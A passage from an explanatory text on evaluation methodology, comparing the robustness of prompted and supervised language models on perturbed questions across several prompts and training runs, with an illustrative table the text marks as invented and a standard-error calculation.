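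Demonstrations that resemble the perturbed set give the prompted model information about the test. If the supervised model trains only on unaltered examples, comparing the two models is fairer when the demonstrations are unaltered too. Researchers can also report a second comparison in which both models are given altered examples.

### Reporting several prompts and training runs

A supervised model's results also vary between training runs, and researchers can compare this variation with a prompted model's variation across prompts. If they also vary the demonstrations in the prompt, the closest equivalent is to vary the supervised model's training sample. Mosbach and colleagues varied the examples for both methods.

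Researchers should test each prompt on both the original and the altered questions, and calculate the drop in score separately for each prompt and training run. Otherwise, a difference between prompts could be mistaken for an effect of the altered questions.

The following figures are invented. Each row lists the accuracies and drops in the same order, so the first prompt scores 84% on the original set and 80% on the perturbed one.

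| | Prompted model, five prompts | Supervised model, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (%) | 84, 82, 80, 76, 68 | 86, 86, 85, 84, 84 |
| Perturbed set (%) | 80, 77, 75, 70, 58 | 78, 77, 76, 74, 75 |
| Drop (points) | 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 | 8, 9, 9, 10, 9 |
| Mean on perturbed set (%) | 72 | 76 |
| Spread on perturbed set (points) | 22 | 4 |
| Worst on perturbed set (%) | 58 | 74 |
| Mean drop (points) | 6 | 9 |

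A researcher who tried only the first prompt would report that the prompted model was more accurate than the supervised model on the perturbed set and lost about half as much accuracy. Averaged over all five prompts, its drop is still smaller, but it is 4 points less accurate on the perturbed set. Its worst result is 16 points below the supervised model's worst.

If s_P and s_S are the standard deviations of the drops over *k* prompts and *r* training runs, the standard error of the difference between the mean drops is

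√(s_P² / k + s_S² / r)

In the example, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the 3-point difference is about 2.7 standard errors. That is borderline evidence with only five prompts and five runs. The formula also leaves out the uncertainty from testing a limited number of questions.

Worst-case scores need more care than averages. The worst of 20 prompts will usually score lower than the worst of five, so a comparison should use as many prompts as training runs. Researchers should also choose the prompts before seeing the results, since anyone can produce a very low worst-case score by writing a confusing instruction. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found among 132,000 prompt variants that higher average performance went with lower variance. But a high average doesn't guarantee low sensitivity. In tests by Seleznyov and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 was more accurate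 than GPT-4.1 and also more sensitive to format.

The most relevant figure depends on how people will use the model. A company that will use a single prompt can test several on a separate set of ordinary questions and keep the best. The relevant figure is then that prompt's score on the perturbed set, provided the perturbed questions were not used to choose it. If thousands of users will write their own prompts, the mean and worst scores across prompts are more informative.
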